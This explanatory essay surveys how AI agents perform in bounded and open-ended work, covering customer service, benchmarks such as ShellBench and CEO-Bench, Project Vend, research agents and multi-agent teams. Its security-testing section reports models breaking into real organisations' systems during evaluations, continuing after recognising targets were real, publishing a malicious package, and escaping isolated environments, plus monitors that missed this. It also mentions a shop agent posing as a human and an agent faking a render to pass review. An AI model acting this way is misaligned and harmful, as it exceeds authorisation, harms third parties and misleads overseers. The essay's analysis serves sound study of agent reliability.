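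Participants described two main obstacles. Agents often lacked information because it was confidential, scattered across departments or written in a company's own programming language. Even when agents had the right information, tests could show that their code ran, but not that it did what the company wanted. People therefore had to review the work, and one safety-regulated company required two people for each code review. As agents produced more code, reviewers found it harder to keep up.

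A bounded use could still save a lot of time. One company said that agents reviewing code had cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours. The evidence is self-reported, and four of the seven large companies had only one participant each, who may not have known about every use of AI there.

The two studies cannot show how quickly bounds are changing, because they covered different companies and used different questions. Software appears to be taking over some approvals. According to Anthropic, its coding tool Claude Code has an "auto mode" with classifiers that block dangerous actions. Such screening lets an agent take many steps without interrupting anyone, but the bound then depends on how reliably the classifier identifies dangerous actions.

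### Customer service

Customer service looks like an easy place to use a bounded agent. Anthropic's guide recommends this use because software can handle refunds and look up orders, and companies can count how many problems the agent resolves. Some suppliers charge only for successful resolutions, which gives them a reason to make the agent work well but also to count doubtful cases as resolved.

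A chatbot can cause losses just by giving a wrong answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It wrongly replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36, and the airline refused to refund the difference between that and the bereavement fare.

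In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ruled that Air Canada's chatbot was part of its website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from the chatbot and ordered it to pay Moffatt $812.02, including interest and fees.

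The answer from Air Canada's chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A link to the right information is therefore a poor safeguard against a wrong answer. The airline could have used code to display the official policy whenever someone asked about bereavement fares. We can't tell from one ruling how often the chatbot was wrong, and the chatbot may not have used a general model, since Air Canada never disclosed how it worked.

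The Swedish payments company Klarna published much better results in February 2024, a month after launching an assistant built on OpenAI's technology. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reproduces the announcement. The assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, which Klarna said was the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11.

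These are real successes for a general model in a bounded job, but the comparison with people may be unfair because the AI may get easier questions. Suppose human agents satisfy 90% of customers with simple questions and 60% of those with disputes, while the AI satisfies 78% of customers with simple questions. If the AI handles only simple questions, and the remaining chats are half simple questions and half disputes, the human agents will satisfy 75% of their customers overall. The AI will score higher even though it is worse at simple questions. Klarna's announcement did not break down the scores by type of question. Some of the drop in repeat inquiries may also come from customers who gave up.

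Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later acknowledged a problem with quality, telling Bloomberg in May 2025 that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how the company organised its customer service, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). After more than a year without hiring, Klarna was recruiting people again. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, cites an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return.

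The change was smaller than many headlines implied. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna was testing a group of remote workers, hoping they would replace the few thousand people its outside contractors employed. Siemiatkowski also wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. Later that month, according to March (2025) in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, he clarified that Klarna was not giving up AI in customer service. Klarna kept the general model and improved the escalation route. It did not publish figures showing how much quality had fallen, or whether the AI or the outsourced staff had caused the decline.

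Salesforce, which sells customer-service agents to other companies, has moved some steps from the model into ordinary code. In December 2025 The Information reported that one customer, the home security company Vivint, had told its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but the agent sometimes didn't. Vivint and Salesforce then set up code to send the survey automatically. This was sensible because sending a survey requires no judgement. It also improved the measurement of satisfaction, since missing surveys could have biased the results if the agent tended to skip them after difficult conversations.

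### Security tests that reached real systems

Before releasing a model, AI companies test its hacking ability by asking it to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. They turn off the safeguards that would normally block such a request, so the test is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems. In summer 2026, several companies discovered that models could reach real systems from tests they had relied on being isolated.

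Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during these tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but nothing enforced that limit. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the test machines had a live connection.

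Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and kept going after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into another organisation's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

The incidents involved only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. Someone reading 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic did not look for them until July, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. OpenAI's models had found a way out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

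Anthropic at first attributed its incidents mainly to the faulty set-up, because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and revised its explanation. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and pursued the task recklessly.

To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from different points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger evidence that the systems were real had little effect on the model's actions until that evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier part of the record were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. It had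 assumed that the real company was a permitted target partly because the company was reachable.

Anthropic was assessing its own models, but the revised explanation is less favourable to the company than the first, which makes it more credible. METR has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to attack anything. Still, a business agent could make a milder version of Opus 4.7's mistake by treating access to a customer's account as permission to change it.

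Google and Meta had similar incidents. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May during tests run by Irregular, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Gemini stopped when it recognised that the companies were real. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google did not consider this a case of misalignment. Meta disclosed an incident with one of its models in August and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*.

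The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the fault lay in the supply chain for AI tests, not in separate failures of four models. The shared supplier explains why companies that built their models separately had the same problem, but not what happened at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because the connection was not accidental, the model's own behaviour must account for more of the harm. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard in these tests.

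In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, but still often enough to need firm bounds. Mythos 5 took such an action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result is uncertain evidence of how they would treat real systems.

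Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the original incidents. Its live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But monitors that examined the record afterwards, including the model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was a simulation. Their errors were therefore correlated with the model's. A monitor that judges actions without reading the model's explanation would avoid this weakness.

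Some of the precautions Anthropic identified are simple. The prompt could have stated which systems the model was allowed to attack, and someone could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began. Similarly, a shop that limits refunds to £50 can test the limit by trying to refund £51.

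## How do general agents perform when given an open-ended job whole?

Most companies tightly limit what their agents can do, so those agents' results are weak evidence of how a general agent would handle a whole job. Researchers study this by giving an agent a goal, a budget and some tools, and letting it choose its own steps. The jobs range from planning a dinner to running a company for 500 days.

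### Everyday office tasks

ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation and its partners released in November 2026, contains 100 everyday tasks based on real requests to AI agents. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) describes a typical task as a request of about 43 words with a workspace of about 188 files, such as emails, spreadsheets and receipts. Some files are out of date, contradict each other or contain malicious instructions. For 90 of the tasks, an AI judge marks the work against a list of criteria, and the agent passes only if it meets every required one. Software checks the other ten. These are the most bounded jobs in this section because the benchmark specifies what counts as success.

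*ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) reports on 53,100 runs with 12 models and five scaffolds. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9%. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% at about a sixth of Astra's cost. The scaffold made little difference. Average pass rates ranged from 42.9% with Claude Code to 45.2% with OpenClaw, the foundation's own scaffold.

An agent can fail four tasks in ten while getting most details right. The judged tasks have about eight criteria each. If an agent had a 94% chance of meeting each one independently, it would pass a whole task only 61% of the time. In one task, agents chose the right restaurant for a group dinner in 522 of 531 runs but met every requirement in only 152. In 331 runs, the only fault was that the agent did not name the files that supported the group's budget or timing. Most of these answers would satisfy someone who only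 needed a restaurant, but an accountant who had to justify a payment would need the evidence. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that 51% of failures involved leaving out information, which the agent had usually already found.

Other failures could have cost money. According to EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026), 15.7% of all runs failed at least one safety check, as did 9.9% of the runs that met the correctness requirements. When agents had to reconcile freight invoices, 40% of runs broke a safety rule about payments, for example by recommending that the company pay the same invoice twice.

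Agents may be improving faster at avoiding more dramatic breaches. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. An agent that stays within its authorised target can still make routine mistakes, such as paying an invoice twice.

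Each agent attempted the ShellBench tasks three times. GPT-6 Astra passed 48.8% of the tasks all three times, 26.3% once or twice, and 24.9% never. The judge caused some of this variation. When the researchers had it mark the same 40 pieces of work repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail.

Professional tasks show a similar gap between doing most of a job and completing it. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on 122 long tasks with verifiable outcomes, drawn from 55 sub-industries. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 77.4% on average but passed only 45.9% of the tasks.

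### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index judges work by whether a paying client would accept it, a standard that is harder to write down. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, developed the index with the data company Scale AI. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) describes the index's 240 real projects, which came from freelancers on Upwork and cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

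An agent receives the client's brief and input files and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare it with a paid professional's work on the same brief. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
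| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each | about 50 each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and the project counts are calculated from its percentages. Given the sampling error with 240 projects, Fable 5.2's true rate could be between about 35% and 48%, which is still far above any earlier model's rate.

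Better scaffolds account for part of the increase. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the July tests gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work. The first agent revised its work until the second was satisfied or the money ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it cost more to run. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is therefore not due to the model alone.

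The researchers also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. They set its threshold using older models, for which its average was about right, but it was far too generous to newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.25%, so people must have rejected at least 65% of the work the judge passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to deliver a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. It built a crude model and made an attractive picture with an image generator. Anyone who opened the 3D file could tell that the picture was fake, but AI judges lack the skill with professional software to do this, for the same reasons AI workers do. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so it can track progress even though it overstates how well newer models perform.

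Agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly on projects that took people longer, so METR's time horizons do not apply to this mixture of work. Agents could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

### Running a simulated company

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests agents in a simulation of running a business, where profit is easy to measure but the effects of a price rise or an advertising campaign are much harder to predict. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent's score is the company's cash at the end, and the run stops early if cash falls below zero.

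Each simulated week, the agent can use 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding product development and negotiating with large customers. It can also search the company's records, but it cannot see what customers want. The simulator gives each customer a private budget and a minimum quality they will accept at each price. Customers subscribe if the product is good enough for its price, and cancel once no plan suits them.

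The effects of a decision are hard to foresee for several reasons. Unhappy customers damage the company's reputation, including among related customer groups. Competitors raise everyone's expectations, partly in response to the agent's own improvements. Most spending pays off weeks later, if at all. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 was down to about $626,000 on day 30. This world is bounded for its designers, who wrote every rule, but the agent has to work out the rules from noisy records.

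Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models ever finished with more than they started with.

| | Cash after the best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no language model | $15.8 million | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |

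Ranking models by their best run favours models whose results vary widely. GPT-5.6 Sol came second among the models with a best run of $11.3 million, but its other two companies failed around day 190. An owner with only one company would care more about those failures than about the best run.

The winning program is simple. It sets three prices and never changes them. It sells to one group of customers, spending $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and $750 a day on advertising to it. It adjusts computing capacity to recent use and stops optional spending if cash falls to $100,000. It does no market research or negotiation.

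However, the comparison favoured the rules. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of them on the same simulated market, with the same random seed, and reported the best. Fable 5 had three attempts and could not carry lessons from one to the next. The program also looked up the best advertising channel in a table that the simulator hides from agents. A fairer test would be to choose the rules in one simulated market and run them in others, without access to the table. The result still shows that a simple, profitable strategy existed and that none of the agents found anything better.

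The difference between the rules and Fable 5 is also small compared with what may be possible. Chen and colleagues estimate that a nearly ideal company could finish with about $2.2 billion. If so, both earned less than 1% of the maximum. The estimate is loose, because they assume the company wins and keeps every group of customers, then multiply the result by 0.49 to allow for delays and other friction. Even if it is ten times too high, there is a lot of room for improvement.

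Newer models may already have overtaken the rules, since Fable 5 needed only 25% more cash to match them and the published results do not include GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2. The choice of scaffold could matter too, since it made a large difference here, unlike in ShellBench. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with Claude Code and Codex than with the researchers' minimal scaffold. In those products, the models took far fewer actions per simulated day, possibly because the products' instructions are written for software engineering.

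### Running a real shop

Real customers can do things that a simulator's designer didn't think of. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business settings, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In this experiment, called Project Vend, the agent could search the web, use email, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers. People from Andon Labs stocked the shelves.

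The shop lost money, and its net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800, Anthropic reported in *Project Vend* (June 2025). The agent could find suppliers for unusual requests, but it ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. Employees persuaded it to give discounts, and it sold metal cubes, which had become popular after a joke request, for less than it had paid. For about a day, it also claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer.

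In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and expanded to New York and London. The agent received better tools for tracking stock, costs and customers. It also had to follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting for a new product. Losing weeks became rare. Anthropic considered the procedures one of the most useful changes, which is consistent with the argument for fixing some steps in advance instead of leaving them to the model.

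Adding a manager helped less. A second agent, acting as chief executive, cut discounts by about 80%, but approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents used similar models and both tended to try to please people, so their errors were correlated. The shopkeeper also remained easy to fool. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried a version in its newsroom, journalists persuaded the agent to give away its stock, including a PlayStation, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt.

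Many of these customers were testing the agent for fun. Ordinary shoppers rarely test an agent this way, though fraudsters would. The models are also old. Chen and colleagues cite a later result from Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending business, in which Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 over a simulated year, averaged over five runs. This result is strong evidence that newer models are better at managing stock and setting prices, but weaker evidence that they could withstand testing by a room full of journalists.

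### Answering a research question

Agents are already good at some AI research tasks with a clear measure of success, such as making a program run faster. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave seven models 36 tasks of this kind between June and early July 2026. Each task started with working but deliberately inefficient code, and software scored every improvement. Agents nearly always produced code that ran. The researchers then examined each model's best solution to each task, and only three of the 252 counted as novel methods. The others mostly adapted or combined established techniques, which is often enough for an engineering team.

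Many research questions have no such score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on two of these in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026), part of the CRUX project. Each was the central question of a paper that was not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that analyses tables has changed in character. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

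For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and paid access to powerful processors. It could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers.

| Criterion | Personas | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

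The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people intervened only to fix the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since nine of the 11 had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

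Kirgis and colleagues identify five reasons why the papers still failed:

1. Poor judgement about what makes good research. The agents rejected promising ideas after tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data, then presented the negative results as findings.
2. Uncreative responses to problems. When reviewers criticised an experiment's design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing a better one.
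3. Little backtracking. The agent working on changed data tried and rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, and never changed direction in the 110 hours that remained before the original deadline.
4. Poor awareness of resources. Both agents spent less than half of their running budget, although neither had a paper that met its own standard.
5. Drifting from instructions. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both final papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

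The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. But it listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents treated them as equally important. It is unclear how good the reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

To check whether the model or the scaffold had caused the poor results, the researchers repeated the question about changed data with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex scaffold. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it made no novel contribution. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

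Bias could have lowered the grades. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. Still, the page limit and the unspent budgets are documented, and the agents' own reviewer agreed that the papers were not good enough. Bias is therefore unlikely to have caused two good papers to be rejected.

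A bigger gap is that the study did not compare the agents with people. The original work took much longer, and many good researchers would also fail to produce a conference paper in six days. The agents could not do the job, but the study does not show that a person with the same time and money could have. Two questions are also too few to estimate a success rate, since agents that succeed on half of such questions would still fail both a quarter of the time.

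A larger study found similar faults but relied less on expert graders. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of models and scaffolds on 100 tasks based on published science. They sorted the failures into 45 patterns and concluded that agents rarely check their results against their evidence, revise what the evidence doesn't support, or question their whole approach. An AI judge labelled most of the runs. It agreed well with human experts overall, although these failures of reflection were harder to identify than, for example, a report that contradicted its own code.

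### Solving famous mathematical problems

AI's record in mathematics in 2026 looks very different. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the pseudonymous analyst djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the previous 33 years combined. The resolved problems include some of the hardest questions people have ever asked, so difficulty alone cannot explain why the research agents failed.

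These problems have a fixed measure of success, even though the route to the answer is open-ended. Nobody could list the steps of a proof in advance, and sometimes people did not know what to prove. For example, computer scientists had long wanted to know how the work of multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers) grows with their size. Many expected the exponent to be 2. OpenAI's AI-generated proof of November 2026 established that it is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Once such a proof exists, mathematicians or proof-checking software can check each line.

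An AI company with a perfect proof checker can succeed even if only one attempt in 1,000 is right, because it can run thousands and keep one that passes. If only one in 1,000 research papers were good, a reviewer who accepted every good paper and just 1% of bad ones would accept about ten bad papers for each good one. Failed proofs also waste only the resources spent on them, whereas a shop cannot try 1,000 prices on the same customer.

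The count of solved problems is evidence of capability but not reliability, because it leaves out failed attempts. The measure of success is also closed only if the goal is to settle the problem. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists argued that mathematicians want understanding, and that solving famous problems is a proxy for it. A proof checker cannot determine whether a proof has improved anyone's understanding.

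### Which kind of openness matters most

General agents seem most likely to fail when the measure of success is left open. The CRUX agents could generate ideas and run experiments, but they could not reliably tell whether a direction was worth another day of work. Agents that received an automatic score for every change did much better, even on work also done in research laboratories.

CEO-Bench complicates this, because cash is an exact measure and most agents still failed. But the final figure arrives after 500 days, too late to guide a decision on day 30. Unforeseeable effects also made the job harder. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitors from the simulator, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better, even though its goal was the same.

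Variety in the situations seems to matter least for the best models. Fable 5.2 matched professionals on two-fifths of the freelance projects, even though the briefs ranged from jewellery to floor plans. Broad training should help most with this kind of variety. However, the ShellBench results are a reason not to rely on a closed measure alone. The benchmark's criteria were fixed, but an agent given a 43-word request has to infer many of them.

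This ranking of the three kinds of openness is tentative because the tests also differ in their models, budgets and standards. A good experiment would vary one kind of openness and keep everything else the same. Fei and colleagues had 70 tasks without a measurable target and 30 with one, but they warn against comparing the two groups because they differed in their mix of fields and the kinds of contribution required.

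Agents are improving quickly at work with a definite product. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about 13 months, doubling roughly every three months. It would pass 100% within another four months at that rate, so growth must slow soon.

AI has improved similarly fast at the work of the research group Epoch AI. When one of the group's researchers tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed every task, and he expected it to succeed at some of them by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on a marking scheme for a broader set of the group's tasks. But in November, none of the six models tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

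The pace of progress is less clear for open-ended research. The CRUX study used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and developers have since released several stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers, with models including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

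## Can open-ended work be assembled from narrow parts?

The CRUX agents received whole research questions and handled them badly. An alternative is to divide each question among many AI systems, each with a job small enough to specify and test. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case for this approach before large language models came into wide use.

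### Drexler's services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed studying very advanced AI by looking at how people produce AI systems and what those systems do, which is mostly to perform tasks for someone. Earlier writers had usually imagined a single mind pursuing its own goals. Drexler called systems that perform tasks "services", which LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines as systems that deliver bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

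In Drexler's model, developing new services would itself be a service. If a hospital needed software to schedule operations and none existed, some services would gather data, others would train a candidate, and others would test it. The collection as a whole would therefore have general intelligence, because it could take on any job, although no single service could.

Such a collection should be easier to test and control than one general agent. Each service has a stated task on which testers can measure its performance, and a budget it cannot exceed. Services can also check each other's work. One could propose designs for a bridge while another looks for ways the bridge might collapse, and a person could then choose a design. MAKER's developers argue similarly that a model that sees only one small step has little opportunity to do harm.

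Companies trained general models and gave them narrow jobs, rather than training a separate model for every task as many readers had pictured. Drexler's argument about bounded tasks still holds, because a general model with a fixed task, budget and deadline meets the definition of a service.

### Three objections

A "tool AI" only computes or advises, and a person approves and carries out every action. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that market pressure would favour agents because tools will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable. Waiting for a person slows a tool down. An agent can also choose what to read, which experiment to run and how long to think, so learning to act well improves its reasoning too.

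Companies' enthusiasm for agents since then supports Gwern. One reply is that much of an agent's ability still comes from a model that was trained to predict a fixed body of text and is not itself an agent. I think a better reply on Drexler's behalf is that a service may act, as long as it acts within limits. Gwern's argument therefore counts more against requiring a person's approval for every action than against bounded tasks.

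Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised a different doubt in *Comments on CAIS* (2019), arguing that some jobs, such as a chief executive's, seem to need one mind with a broad picture of the organisation. Whether to cut a price may depend on what the engineers can build, what a rival is planning and who is about to resign. A service given only the sales figures would lack most of this information.

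Drexler's defenders can point out that companies already divide knowledge among departments. But companies also employ people to decide what each department should do and to combine the results. Whoever does this for a collection of AI services may need the general ability that the collection was supposed to make unnecessary.

### People who each saw one piece

Ought, a research non-profit, used human volunteers to test factored cognition, the idea that a group can solve a hard problem even when each member sees only a small part of it. In one early exercise, programmers worked in relay, each spending ten minutes on a problem before passing it to the next person with some notes.

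Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues (2020) tested a more formal version in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. They wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, using quotations from the reviews as evidence. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. The group could detect some bad arguments, because an argument for a false claim usually contained an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method brittle even for arguments of only a few steps.

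A made-up example shows why disagreement is so damaging. Suppose people wrongly reject 15% of valid steps and catch 70% of invalid ones. A sound five-step argument then passes 44% of the time, and one with a single bad step passes 16% of the time. The method favors sound arguments but still rejects most of them. At 20 steps, only 4% of sound arguments pass.

Participants also lost context. A sentence that praises a film may be sarcastic, and someone who sees only that sentence can't tell.

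Ought later replaced the volunteers with language models. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert and colleagues (2023) split questions about scientific papers into smaller ones, looked for the step that caused each wrong answer, and improved the split. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a clinical trial, and from 38% to 69% on a set of questions about language-technology papers. But people had to redesign the split for each kind of question.

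### When teams of agents help

Adding agents speeds up only the part of a job that they can do at the same time. If a share s of the work has to happen in order, N agents can finish the job faster by a factor of at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a tenth of a task has to be done in sequence, ten agents are at most 5.3 times as fast as one, and 1,000 agents are at most 9.9 times as fast. Real teams do worse because they also have to communicate. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* estimates that teams typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, because agents repeat each other's reading, send messages and summarise their results for whoever takes over.

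*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) measured the effect on quality by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. The comparison covered 180 combinations, using models from three companies and four benchmarks. In one kind of team, the agents never communicated. In another, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. Every arrangement had the same total token budget.

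A team of agents with a coordinator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can examine revenue, costs and market conditions separately. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task in which each action changes what is possible next. Teams also tended not to improve results once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task. Errors spread 17.2 times as much in teams whose agents never communicated as they did with a single agent, compared with 4.4 times as much in teams with a coordinator.

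The fixed token budget put teams at a disadvantage, because their messages used tokens that a single agent could spend on the task. A company that cares more about speed than cost might accept this overhead. The exact percentages also come from 2025 models. But results on the financial and planning tasks differed greatly, as we would expect given the need for weakly coupled steps.

### How teams fail

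In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues examined more than 1,600 records of LLM agents working in teams, drawn from seven software frameworks. Experts read about 150 of the records closely to identify 14 kinds of failure, and an AI judge then helped label the rest.

| Where the failure arose | Share | Common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | Repeating steps, ignoring the task description, not knowing when to stop |
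| Between agents | 32% | Drifting off the task, not asking for clarification, acting against their own reasoning |
| Checking the result | 24% | Missing, incomplete or wrong checks |

One framework produced a chess program that compiled but did not enforce the rules of chess. The framework's checking agent had confirmed that the code ran, which was easier to check than whether it enforced the rules.

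In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, Meiklejohn (2026) thinks failures between agents are the hardest to fix. Better instructions can clarify an agent's role, but they do not help it work out what information the other agents need. Meiklejohn therefore recommends restructuring the team.

Better models may help too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described tests in which groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that pointed to the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups using other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

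The shop could easily create this problem. Suppose one agent reads the order history, another the refund policy, and a third the courier's messages. All three have information that the parcel left the warehouse, which is a reason to refuse a refund. Only the third has read that the van caught fire, and the team needs that agent to report the fire and the others to revise their conclusions.

Anthropic also asked teams to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. Some teams had prescribed roles, some had a chief executive, and some organised themselves, but the structure made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing controls and steep learning curves. In teams of 80, the older models proposed nearly 1,000 changes to the code and left most of them unmerged, often because the changes conflicted. Some newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only Claude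 Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes.

These results fit a prediction in Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) that prompts alone would not remain the main way to make agents cooperate. They also show the limits of cooperation, since a team can merge its code smoothly and still build a game that people don't want to play.

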